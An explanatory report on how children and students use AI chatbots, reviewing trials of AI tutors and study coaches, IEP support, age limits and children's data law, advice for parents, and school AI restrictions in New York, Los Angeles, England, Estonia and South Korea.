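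Guidance in using AI may matter more than access to it. Gallegos, an economist at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, found in a randomised trial that guided use of a course's AI assistant raised university students' performance by 0.21 standard deviations and their chance of passing the exam by 12 percentage points. He attributes the gains more to the guidance than to the decision to use the assistant.

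A parent can check both what a child knows and how well she judges it by asking her, before a short test on paper, to predict how many of ten questions she will get right. If she predicts nine and gets five, she is overconfident and would have stopped revising too soon, which the mark alone wouldn't show. If she correctly predicts five, whatever help she has been using hasn't misled her about how much she knows.

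### What nobody has measured in children

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned of a loop in which students hand more and more of their thinking to AI and their abilities decline. Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) compares the decline to what happens in ageing brains. The loop is plausible, and Liu and colleagues propose a similar one, in which each use of AI makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. But they tested people only once, for 15 minutes, and showing a loop would take repeated sessions over months.

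*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich in which people who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, especially the youngest participants. Surveys like this can't show whether AI use caused the difference, because people who find thinking hard may be more likely to turn to AI.

The persistence, surrender and donation experiments all used adults, and the UMass students were undergraduates. The Chinese county study has 30 months of schoolchildren's marks, and Rismanchian and colleagues have ten years of data on how long pupils spent on maths problems, but neither study asked children how well they thought they were doing. Rismanchian and colleagues measured lost knowledge only in college students. A child of ten who grows up with a chatbot might become worse at judging her own work than an adult who first used one at 30, because she never developed that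 skill. She might also become better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. No study has followed children for long enough to find out.

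## Planning study and setting rules at home

Parents have to decide what a ten-year-old or a fifteen-year-old may do with a chatbot before long-term studies are available. Many of these decisions concern planning. Families ask chatbots for study timetables, home-schooling curricula, advice on schools and help with special educational needs long before university comes up.

### Timetables, home curricula and choice of school

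No published study seems to have tested whether students who follow a chatbot's timetable do better in exams than students who make their own. The educational chatbots studied up to 2023 mostly helped students find materials and keep track of their work, and few helped them set goals or draw up a plan.

Chatbot-written curricula for home-schooling also seem to be untested. A chatbot can produce a year of lessons in a minute, but a parent may not notice that it has put percentages before fractions or left out a topic. It is safer to start from a curriculum that an education authority or textbook publisher has already sequenced, and ask the chatbot only to spread it over the weeks available. The parent can then tick off the official objectives against the plan to find any that are missing. Parents also need to check the law separately, because some American states require particular subjects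 or a yearly assessment, and Germany allows home-schooling only in rare cases.

The evidence on choosing a school is indirect. Urban Institute researchers found that models were weak on figures for individual schools, which parents want when comparing two schools. Admission can also depend on which side of a road a family lives on, so the school or local authority has to confirm eligibility. A chatbot is more useful for preparing for a visit, for instance by suggesting what to ask about a shy child or high staff turnover.

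### Trials of AI as a study coach

Planning is part of what psychologists call self-regulated learning, in which students set their own goals, choose how to study, track their progress and change their approach when it isn't working. *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) reports the main randomised trial of AI support for self-regulated learning in schools. The trial tested two kinds of AI prompt with 371 German pupils in grades 7 to 9. One kind asked pupils to think about how the material could be useful to them, and the other encouraged them to use learning strategies.

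*KI in der Bildung*, a policy paper by Fütterer, Steinhäuser and colleagues (2026) that summarises the trial, reports that the usefulness prompts helped keep pupils' belief in the material's usefulness steady. That is a modest result, since a pupil can find algebra useful and still not plan any revision. The summary doesn't mention better marks or planning. Many pupils didn't want to use the AI for demanding strategies and expected it to give them solutions.

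The policy paper also gives a reason not to let a chatbot make the plan at all. It compares AI that does a student's work to an exoskeleton, which lets her lift more without building muscle. An AI that sets every task and decides what comes next could teach her the subject well and still leave her unable to organise her own studying. But the paper accepts that a well-designed system could show students how to plan and prompt them to set goals, as a good teacher does.

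*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) gives some support to the worry. It describes two five-week randomised trials with 387 high-school physics students. In the first, which had 121 students and made the AI system compulsory, low achievers who got AI hints improved by 0.67 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 75th from the bottom. High achievers' self-regulated learning fell by 0.48 SD. Each estimate comes from a few dozen students at most, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but it makes sense that compulsory guidance would help students who had no method and hinder those who already had one.

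Good intentions don't seem to be enough either. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), 98 German ninth-graders chose goals from a list, then used an AI tutor to prepare for a maths exam. While 12% wanted just the final solutions, 70% wanted the AI to check their understanding. But at least half of them never asked it to check anything. Students had to send at least six messages, and half sent seven or fewer. They described what they didn't understand in about 6% of messages and judged the tutor's answers in about 3%. Another AI model sorted the messages into these types, and experts were still checking its work.

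The students' average score fell from 67.5% before the session to 56.9% after it. This is weak evidence that the tutor did harm, because the first test covered linear and quadratic functions and the second covered applying maths to real situations, which may be harder. The study also had no comparison group.

### Judging and repairing a four-week exam plan

A parent can judge a plan without knowing whether a chatbot wrote it, because research on learning gives fairly clear criteria.

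*Implementing Learning Principles with a Personal AI Tutor* (2023) reviews evidence that people remember more when they spread study over time than when they bunch it together. A good study plan therefore returns to each topic several times.

It should also make the student answer questions from memory instead of rereading her notes, for the same reason that she should work out her homework herself. According to *Implementing Learning Principles with a Personal AI Tutor*, the questions have to be the right difficulty, since a student who gets everything right or everything wrong gains little.

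Mixing topics within a session makes her work out which method each problem needs, whereas on a page of twenty percentage problems she already knows the method. The evidence for mixing is less consistent than for the other two, and *Education in the Era of Neurosymbolic AI* (2024) points out that the benefit may depend on the material and the task. Mixing probably suits similar-looking maths problems better than a first encounter with a new topic.

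Finally, the plan needs time for feedback. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) cites research showing that feedback is most useful when it is specific and timely. Feedback on a practice paper done on the last evening is neither specific nor timely, even if someone marks the paper carefully.

Suppose a student has a 45-minute maths exam on a Monday, four weeks away, covering algebra, percentages, geometry and statistics. She can manage four 45-minute sessions a week, on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. She asks a chatbot for "a revision plan" and gets this invented but plausible answer:

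| Week | Weak plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra: reread notes, watch videos, do exercises |
| 2 | Percentages: the same |
| 3 | Geometry: the same |
| 4 | Statistics: the same, then a practice paper on Saturday |

The plan looks orderly, and every topic gets about the same time. But she last sees algebra on the first Saturday, 23 days before the exam. She does her only practice paper two days before the exam, when she can do little about what it shows. Here is a repaired version with the same sixteen sessions:

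| Week | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past paper 1, without notes | Correct the paper, then algebra | Percentages, with five algebra questions from memory | Geometry, with a short quiz on algebra and percentages |
| 2 | Statistics, with a short quiz on geometry | Mixed questions on all four topics | Weakest topic so far | Mixed questions on all four topics |
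| 3 | Past paper 2, timed | Correct the paper | The two weakest topics | Mixed questions on all four topics |
| 4 | Past paper 3, timed | Correct the paper | Mixed questions, mostly of types she got wrong | Short quiz on earlier mistakes |

No topic now goes more than seven days without practice. She gets her first marked paper 27 days before the exam, and her mistakes on it determine what she works on during four later days. A parent should tell her beforehand that the first paper will probably go badly and that its purpose is to find the gaps.

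She could get this plan from the same chatbot by giving it the exam date, the topics, her free sessions and her latest marks. She would ask it to return to every topic weekly, put questions before notes and leave a session for corrections after each paper. She should make the first draft herself, even if it is rough. She also needs to tell the chatbot how each session went so that it can update the plan. The past papers should come from the exam board, because a chatbot's own questions may be easier than the real ones. No trial has tested this particular plan.

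### Support for special educational needs

In the United States, a child with a disability who needs special education has an individualized education program (IEP), a legal document that sets out goals and the support the school must provide. Most research on AI and IEPs is about teachers. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which Rakap randomly assigned 22 new special-education teachers to write goals, with or without ChatGPT, for children with autism. The teachers with ChatGPT took less time, and raters judged their goals better. Edutopia reports a 2025 study that found similar quality in goals written by experienced teachers and goals drafted by a chatbot from the same student profile.

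Both studies assessed how well the goals were written, and neither shows that the children made more progress. School policy also lags behind practice. Blad (2025), in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, reported that many districts had no policy on using AI to help write IEPs. Experts told Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, that using AI without proper safeguards could break student privacy law.

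Parents also use chatbots to understand the terms in individualized education programs (IEPs) and to prepare for meetings about them. In *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?*, a former teacher told Stone that parents use them to turn school goals into goals for home. *Agency in the Algorithm*, a report by the American education non-profit Bellwether, notes that translation and plain summaries may help families who face a language barrier or have little specialist support. No study seems to have measured whether parents who prepare this way get better support for their child.

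Checking whether goals are measurable is one of the safer uses of a chatbot. It can go through a dozen goals and list those with no starting point, target or date. "Will improve her reading" is too vague for a parent to check. "Will read 80 words a minute by June, up from 55 now" implies, over 30 school weeks, a gain of about eight words a minute by week ten. If she is still at 56 then, the parent has a reason to ask for a meeting.

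Legal disputes are riskier. In Georgia Appleseed's test, a chatbot decided that a boy probably had a disability and drafted a legal threat. A technical assistance centre has since published a guide for parents on using AI in disagreements with schools, which includes cautions (Arundel, 2026, *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*). A parent can get advice from a human advocate before sending anything.

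Whatever a family uses a chatbot for, the child's name, school and diagnosis report should stay out of the chat. Bellwether describes an exercise in a Californian school district where parents, teachers and students disagreed about whether to use AI to explain a medical result. They reached a similar compromise by discussing how to ask for the explanation without uploading anything that identified the patient.

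### Age limits and how children get round them

The main chatbots have different age limits. The companies change their terms often, so parents should check the current version.

| Chatbot | Minimum age for an ordinary account | Under 13 | What parents can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | No accounts | Study hours and other settings, after linking accounts |
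| Gemini | 13 in most countries, higher in some | Only through a Google account that a parent manages | Whether the child can use Gemini |
| Claude | 18 | No accounts | Nothing, since minors may not use it |

Google opened Gemini to under-13s in 2025 through Family Link, its system for supervising children's accounts. A younger child can legitimately use the other two chatbots only if an adult does the typing.

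Many children ignore the age limits. Bellwether cites a 2026 American study in which 20.5% of 10- to 12-year-olds and 9.4% of 8- and 9-year-olds used generative AI apps on their devices. A child can type a false date of birth or use a parent's account. Since 2024, OpenAI has let people use ChatGPT without an account. Permission rules are also easy to evade, because a 14-year-old can tick the box for her mother.

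In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and giving those it judges to be minors a more restricted version. This catches some minors who give a false birthday, but a ten-year-old correctly identified as under 18 may still get the version for teenagers. Stronger checks, such as a selfie or an identity document, require giving the company or its contractor more personal data.

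### Rules on children's data

The main American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, requires companies to get a parent's verified consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Revised rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, also require separate consent before a company shares a child's data with other firms for purposes the service doesn't need, and forbid companies from keeping the data indefinitely.

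COPPA applies only if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows that a user is under 13. A general chatbot isn't aimed at children, and a company that receives a false date of birth may not know the user's real age. COPPA also doesn't protect children once they turn 13. FERPA protects school records, but it regulates only schools, so it doesn't cover the copy of a school report that a mother uploads to a consumer chatbot.

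Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages. When an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, a parent must give it if the child is under 16, though countries may lower this age to 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Spain 14. But the age rule doesn't apply when a company relies on one of the other legal grounds for using data, such as needing it to provide the service. Families can ask a company to delete a child's data, but this can't easily undo AI training that has already used it.

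Enforcement of age limits has been uneven. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly because OpenAI had no way to check users' ages. Yet by 2025, 84% of Germans aged 12 to 19 had used ChatGPT, according to a survey cited in a policy paper by Fütterer and colleagues.

### What parents want

*How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026), a March article in Education Week, reports on a survey of 1,511 parents of American public-school pupils. The polling firm Echelon Insights ran the survey in February for the National Parents Union, which campaigns for parents to have more say in education.

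| Parents who wanted chatbots to | Share |
|---|---|
| Show a warning before sensitive topics such as violence or self-harm | 86% |
| Alert parents if a child discusses anything harmful or illegal | 85% |
| Require a parent's permission before a minor can use them | 79% |

Only 56% of the parents believed that their children were using chatbots, and 52% saw equal benefits and downsides to AI in schools, so most of them wanted limits without being against the technology. The campaign group chose the topics, and questions about protecting children usually get high agreement. Parents might have answered differently if the survey had mentioned drawbacks, for instance that effective permission checks could require an identity document from every parent. Alerts also reduce teenagers' privacy, and some teenagers may stop asking about things they need help with.

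Parents also disagree with some lawmakers about how to get these protections. A House committee advanced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require platforms to offer parental tools and limit addictive features. Supporters say it helps parents protect their children, but the National Parents Union opposes it because it would override stronger state laws. Critics also say companies would still have no duty to find out whether a user is a minor.

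Parental controls and consent work only if parents understand what they are agreeing to. Vilcarino describes a survey of 2,290 American mothers in which only one in five felt sure they knew both the risks and how to guard against them.

### A procedure for home

The following rules are inferred from the evidence, and no study has tested them as a set. The age bands are based on the companies' terms and how much supervision children usually have, because research doesn't show that anything changes at a particular age.

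| Age | What the child does first, alone | What the chatbot may do | What an adult decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Reads, writes and calculates on paper | Answer questions that an adult types | Whether to use it at all |
| 10 to 12 | Tries every question on paper | Give hints or a quiz, with an adult in the room | Which account, subjects and times |
| 13 to 15 | Makes a full attempt at homework and a rough timetable | Explain mistakes in a tutoring mode, set practice questions, criticise the timetable | Account settings, and when to cut back |
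| 16 to 18 | Writes down her aims, and drafts her own essays and plans | Explain topics, question her drafts, suggest courses she hasn't considered | What the family can pay |

The second column matters most, because students in the trials lost most when the chatbot did the practice for them. The rule probably matters less for older, motivated students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran a trial with 334 university students who had a financial reason to do well in an exam. Some had to read the textbook alone before using an AI tutor, and others had the tutor from the start. The tutor improved learning without displacing reading, so parents of a hard-working 17-year-old can relax the rule if her marks on work done without AI don't fall.

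Every two weeks, the child takes an unaided test, a longer version of the two-question homework check. An adult picks ten questions from the past two weeks' work in one subject, changes the details and sits nearby while she answers. The subject can change each time, with more tests in those where she uses the chatbot most. For essay subjects, she can write two paragraphs from memory on a recent topic, and the adult can compare them with her homework.

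Parents should set the rule for cutting back in advance to avoid arguments later. If a child's homework marks are around 80% or higher but she gets five or fewer of the ten test questions right, she does that subject without the chatbot for two weeks and then takes another test. She can use the chatbot again once she scores seven or more.

The threshold of five is a compromise between taking the chatbot away unfairly and missing a student who is struggling. A student who can do 80% of such questions would score five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so with 20 tests a year she would lose the chatbot unfairly about once every year and a half. A student who can do only half of them would score five or fewer about 62% of the time, and would do so at least once in two tests in the same subject about 86% of the time. In the Chinese county, exam losses grew over about six months, so even monthly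 tests in her main subject would leave time to act before most of the damage.

A low score can also come from a hard topic, a bad night's sleep or a teacher's absence. If the child still scores five or fewer after a month without the chatbot, the chatbot probably isn't the main problem, and the parent should take the test papers to the teacher.

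## Keeping chatbots out of schools

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced restrictions on generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. The restrictions were meant to keep most of their students from using chatbots in class. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before and reversed that decision within a year.

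### The first bans and their reversal

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released it. New York followed in January 2023, blocking it on school devices and networks. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. But by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to embrace ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into a more permissive policy.

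New York later set up an AI policy office. Los Angeles let students aged 13 and over use approved tools once they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and read the district's rules. In March 2024 the district launched its own AI learning platform, called Ed, but took the chatbot offline within months, when the company that built it ran into financial trouble. *AI and Education across California Schools*, a research review, counts Los Angeles among the prominent failures of AI in education. Later, an AI product caused an uproar at a Los Angeles school, and parents nicknamed the episode "Pippigate", according to LAist, the city's public radio station.

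### How the restrictions came back

In March 2026 New York City published a first AI playbook. The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026) reports that teachers could use AI for lesson ideas and drafting but never to give grades or decide punishments. For students, a traffic-light system put almost every use in the yellow category, which left the decision to each teacher. In *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) complains that the March guidelines "restricted nothing", which is nearly true of the rules for students but unfair to those for staff.

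The AI Moratorium Coalition of teachers, students and parents had already formed in autumn 2025, and a separate parents' group campaigned for caution. A majority of the City Council endorsed a pause. In June 2026 the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, shelved the guidance and conceded that it had "missed the mark". In July he asked for a pause on buying software. The moratorium followed about a week before the school year began, and Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that schools still didn't know exactly which tools it covered.

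In Los Angeles, the campaign was about screens in general. Langreo and Prothero (2026) reported in *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* that the school board voted unanimously in April 2026 to draw up limits on screen time. The board approved the limits in June and left AI to a new committee. At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, senior officials revealed that they had already blocked generative AI for every student, acting on their own authority and in the spirit of the screen-time vote. According to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, this surprised board members. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the old policy still applied, and Nick Melvoin was uneasy that the board hadn't authorised the change, though neither objected to the change itself. Parents from the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, who had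 come to demand a moratorium, rewrote their speeches while they waited to speak.

### What New York stopped and what it still allows

New York's moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers students from 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. That is nearly 600,000 children, or two thirds of the city's public school students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). They may not use any software in which they interact directly with generative AI. The city is also switching off the AI features in about 38 teaching products, or dropping the product where it can't.

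Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, are off limits in every grade. Hidalgo adds that the city blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for students of all ages.

Up to 50,000 high-school students, about one in six, may use one of five approved tools. A trained teacher has to supervise, and no school may run the tools in more than five classes. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the expected use:

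| Tool | What students do with it | Expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence in writing | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Maths with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Apps made for particular assignments | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
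| Intel AI-Ready Schools | A project on a local problem | One period a week for a semester |

Every high-school student must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its proper uses. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need, and vocational courses may use AI under supervision.

Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work. They may not use it for grading, for monitoring behaviour or for decisions about promotion and graduation, and only qualified staff may counsel students.

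By late November the moratorium had not changed, but the city had added some details. Each student may take part in only one pilot, and an advisory group of students, teachers, parents, officials and experts will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

### The Los Angeles block

Los Angeles's block covers more ages but is weaker in every other respect. It applies to all of the district's roughly 378,000 students, including those in high school, but only when they use a district laptop or tablet or sign in to a school account on a personal computer. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, explains that filtering software called Lightspeed blocks any site or app that it classes as an AI tool. Students can still use AI on their phones, or on a personal computer after signing out of the school account. Teachers may still use AI.

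The district told the trade publication K-12 Dive that the restrictions apply while it reviews how AI should be used in teaching. The committee will make recommendations to the board by the end of the school year. Its next meeting is on 9 December 2026. Gonez has said she doesn't expect the pause to be permanent.

### England's minister and the American states

In November 2026 Paul Waugh, a British education minister, said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reports that he was answering a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots".

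The remark doesn't seem to amount to a ban. A week earlier, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the government had proposed safety standards for products including AI tutoring tools, which it would hardly need if it meant to keep them all out. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, had reported in June that it planned AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils. Waugh may have meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products built for teaching, and that would fit both plans. Education is devolved, so ministers in London set school policy only for England.

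Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, has taken a similar line. In October he warned against "undiscriminating" use of AI and called handing students' thinking over to it an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (2026). He was objecting to a way of using AI, so a school could address his concern without a ban.

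Few American states have gone as far as the two cities. Utah passed a law in 2026 that stops schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students, and limits screen time, especially for the youngest. Seven states, some led by Republicans and others by Democrats, passed laws in 2026 on devices and digital tools in schools, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* In Chicago, school board candidates signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI, according to Walker (2026) in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*.

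### The case for restriction

The campaigners' best evidence concerns lost practice, which is the most likely reason for the exam losses in the Turkish trial and the Chinese county study. Younger students in the Chinese study lost more than older ones, which supports New York's decision to be strictest with younger children. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to gauge what students know. These are impressions, but they carry some weight because teachers mark the work.

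Much of this harm happens outside school, though, when children do homework on a phone or a family computer. New York's moratorium also removes products that can't do children's homework for them, such as Amira, which listens to young children read aloud.

Campaigners also argue that nobody has shown that AI helps children learn. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that AI's impact on students is largely untested. That is less true than in 2023, because trials in Sierra Leone and elsewhere have found gains from supervised AI tutors. But in Tennessee, whose middle schools most resemble New York's, the gains were small and may have come from ordinary practice software. So a New York school probably loses little by going without an AI tutor for a year. This argument weakens the longer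 a moratorium lasts, because the city's middle schools can't run a trial like Tennessee's while the tools are banned.

LSE warns in a press release that technology in British schools collects a lot of data about children, which companies can use for profiling, marketing and training AI. The concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to school software without AI. Blocking a chatbot at school may even leave a child less protected, because a company that supplies New York's schools must sign an agreement on how it handles student data, while no school negotiates such terms for a teenager who uses a chatbot on her own account at home.

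The ban on companion chatbots is easier to defend because it takes away almost no teaching, and a child who confides in software at school may not tell an adult who could help. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher in the moratorium coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers are especially vulnerable and that the wider restrictions should cover high schools too. She worries about students treating chatbots as free therapy, but that is a weak reason to stop the approved pilots, in which a student might spend 20 minutes a week on maths with a teacher in the room.

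New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended the policy by pointing out that AI companies exist to make a profit, but so do textbook publishers, and schools still buy from them. A large district can, however, use restrictions to bargain. Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York parents' group, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features of their products. The threat is credible because New York has about 900,000 students, and few education companies would want to lose it as a customer. Whether it works will be clear only when companies come back with changed products.

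### What opponents say

Restrictions at school do little to stop children from using chatbots at home, as many already do. Even on school devices, AI is hard to separate from other software. Google's search engine now puts an AI summary above its results, so Los Angeles told students not to interact with it. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that switching off generative AI for whole schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible, because so many products now contain it. Clancy calls this a lazy argument, and she has a point, since a rule can reduce copying in class without stopping all of it. But a district that blocks chatbots can't assume its students have stopped using them.

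Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise and used to teach in New York, objects that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones miss out. Pew's survey found that heavy use was more common in poorer homes, which suggests that poorer children don't lack access. His objection is stronger if it is about guidance, because poorer students may be using chatbots a great deal with nobody to show them how, and New York's compulsory AI lessons don't start until high school. A council member quoted in the mayor's announcement praised AI lessons for younger children, but the city's policy page describes none.

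Supervised access wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap either, since the stronger students gained the most in Sierra Leone.

Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Walker that sweeping bans could take useful tools away from children with special needs and those learning English. New York's rules include exceptions that largely address this concern, but in practice these depend on each school knowing that a tool is allowed and on parents knowing that they can ask.

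Opponents can also point out that the first bans didn't last. This shows that bans are hard to sustain, but not that they were a mistake, and nobody seems to have measured how they affected learning. Conditions have also changed since 2023, when the districts were reacting to a new product and few parents had a view. Now organised groups in both cities will fight any attempt to lift the restrictions, and students have had more than three years to get used to chatbots. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found both experts and students divided.

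### What the moratoriums would have to measure

New York City stopped AI use in class for all its younger students at once, so no similar group in the city still uses it there. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare the city's test results with those of other districts in the state that allow AI and give the same tests. But the city introduced screen-time limits at the same time, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two policies.

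Any effect on test scores would probably be small. Suppose 40% of students let a chatbot do their homework and lose 0.2 standard deviations each, about the loss in the Turkish trial. If the restrictions stop a quarter of them, the average gain across all students is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations. The gap between districts' scores can easily change by that much in a year for other reasons. Flat results in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that the moratorium had failed, or that chatbots are harmless.

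Other data would be more informative:

| What to find out | Data needed | What the districts have |
|---|---|---|
| Did chatbot use fall, or move to phones? | Anonymous surveys of students, repeated during the year | Los Angeles can log activity only on its own devices and accounts |
| Did students learn more? | Supervised tests, compared with districts that allow AI | State tests, which New York's younger students take in spring |
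| Did anyone lose help they needed? | Requests for exceptions, and how many schools refused | Individual education plans, which don't record refusals by themselves |
| Did companies respond? | Which of the 38 products came back, and what had changed | The city's own software reviews |

Surveys are the most urgent, and neither city appears to have asked students about using chatbots at home just before the restrictions began. A survey now could still show whether use is rising or falling, but not how much it changed in September.

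New York's advisory group has to report in April 2027, but the state gives its yearly tests in spring and publishes the results months later, so the group will almost certainly have to write its recommendations without those results. It could instead use the shorter reading and maths assessments that schools already give during the year.

The high-school pilots could produce better evidence because the city can still choose which schools get the tools. Any high school can apply, and the schools that do will probably be keener on technology than the rest. If too many apply, the city could pick among them by lottery and compare the schools chosen with those turned down, which would make the pilots a randomised trial. In late November, the city was still working on what it calls a limited evaluation plan.

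The caps on use will make any benefit hard to detect. Twenty minutes a week on Edia comes to about 12 hours over a 36-week school year, roughly what classes in the Sierra Leone trial were supposed to do in a single term. If Edia helped students as much per hour as Khan Academy's exercises did in Tennessee, they would gain about 0.08 SD. A trial would need about 2,500 students in each group to detect that reliably, and several times as many if the city assigned whole schools instead of individual students.

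## Bringing chatbots into schools

Estonia began giving upper-secondary students their own chatbot in January 2026, eight months before New York and Los Angeles restricted chatbots. South Korea had already tried a larger project, putting AI into textbooks, but had reversed course within six months. China and the US federal government also want AI in schools, but they have mostly relied on rules, guidance and existing grants instead of a national product.

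| | Pupils | Tool | Cost | Teacher training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | About 20,000 in grades 10 and 11 in the first year | A version of ChatGPT that asks questions | €4 million for the first year | Free AI accounts and study groups in schools | Randomised trial under way |
| South Korea | Grades 3, 4, 7 and 10, in schools that opted in | AI textbooks for maths, English and computing | Over 1.2 trillion won (£650 million) of public money | $760 million over three years | State audit of how much schools used them |
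| China | All primary and secondary pupils | Products that local authorities approve | No single programme budget | National and local courses | No known national evaluation |
| United States (federal) | None directly, since districts decide | None prescribed | Existing grants | Priority for AI in training grants | No known evaluation of the policy |

### Estonia's chatbot that asks questions

Estonia's AI Leap programme is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers into the country's schools in the 1990s. If a student asks for an essay on the Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers built the app together, and its developers test it against 19 criteria from Estonian educational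 psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

Teachers got premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December. TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the programme, reports that 154 of 156 schools had joined by the end of the first year, and that 130 had signed up for the student app. Its figures for May 2026 fell short of its own targets:

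| | Target | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited students who had opened an account | 80% | 62% |
| Student account holders who used the app that month | 60% | 46% |
| Invited teachers who had opened an account | 80% | 75% |
| Teacher account holders who used it that month | 60% | 54% |

About 29% of the invited students therefore used the app that month, compared with 48% if both targets had been met. But the app had been available to students for only four months, and the number with accounts had risen from 7,700 in March to 12,417.

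Many students preferred the ordinary chatbot. In a spring survey, 182 students gave the app an average of 3.07 for overall satisfaction, against a target of 4.2. About 20% were keen to recommend it, while 48% gave it a poor score on that question. Their main complaint was that it asked too many questions, though some praised it for this. Students with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the scores are only a rough guide. The foundation plans to make the app more flexible, which should please students, but an app that gives answers sooner would lose its main advantage over free ChatGPT.

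Schools also differed in how far they had got. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes 33 interviews in five schools between February and April. In some schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password.

No results on learning seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial with more than 9,000 students, and the foundation expects interim findings this school year and the main results in 2027–28. Because nearly every school got access at once, researchers can't easily find similar students without access. They may have to compare students who use different versions of the app, or who get more or less encouragement to use it.

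This school year the programme is expanding to new tenth-graders and vocational schools, a group the foundation puts at 38,000 students. Pupils in basic school (grades 1 to 9) don't get the app, but up to 15,000 of their teachers can get tools and training. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that some people find this too hesitant. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, concedes that younger pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

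The first year's €4 million comes to about €200 for each student with access, and it also paid for the teachers' side of the program. Companies and the ministry split the cost. The price may not stay low. The risk assessment that the AI Leap foundation commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists 12 risks, including a price increase by a foreign supplier, a loss of honesty in assessment, extra work for teachers and an app whose values conflict with Estonia's.

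Other countries may struggle to copy the programme. Its chief operations officer told Irish parliamentarians that this is perhaps easier for a small country, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

The South Korean government promised that AI textbooks would personalise learning, help prevent dropouts and cut teachers' workload, Rest of World reported. Publishers wrote software for maths, English and computing, and schools began using it in March 2025. These were mostly digital lessons and exercises, so their failure is better evidence of how to introduce technology than of whether chatbots teach well.

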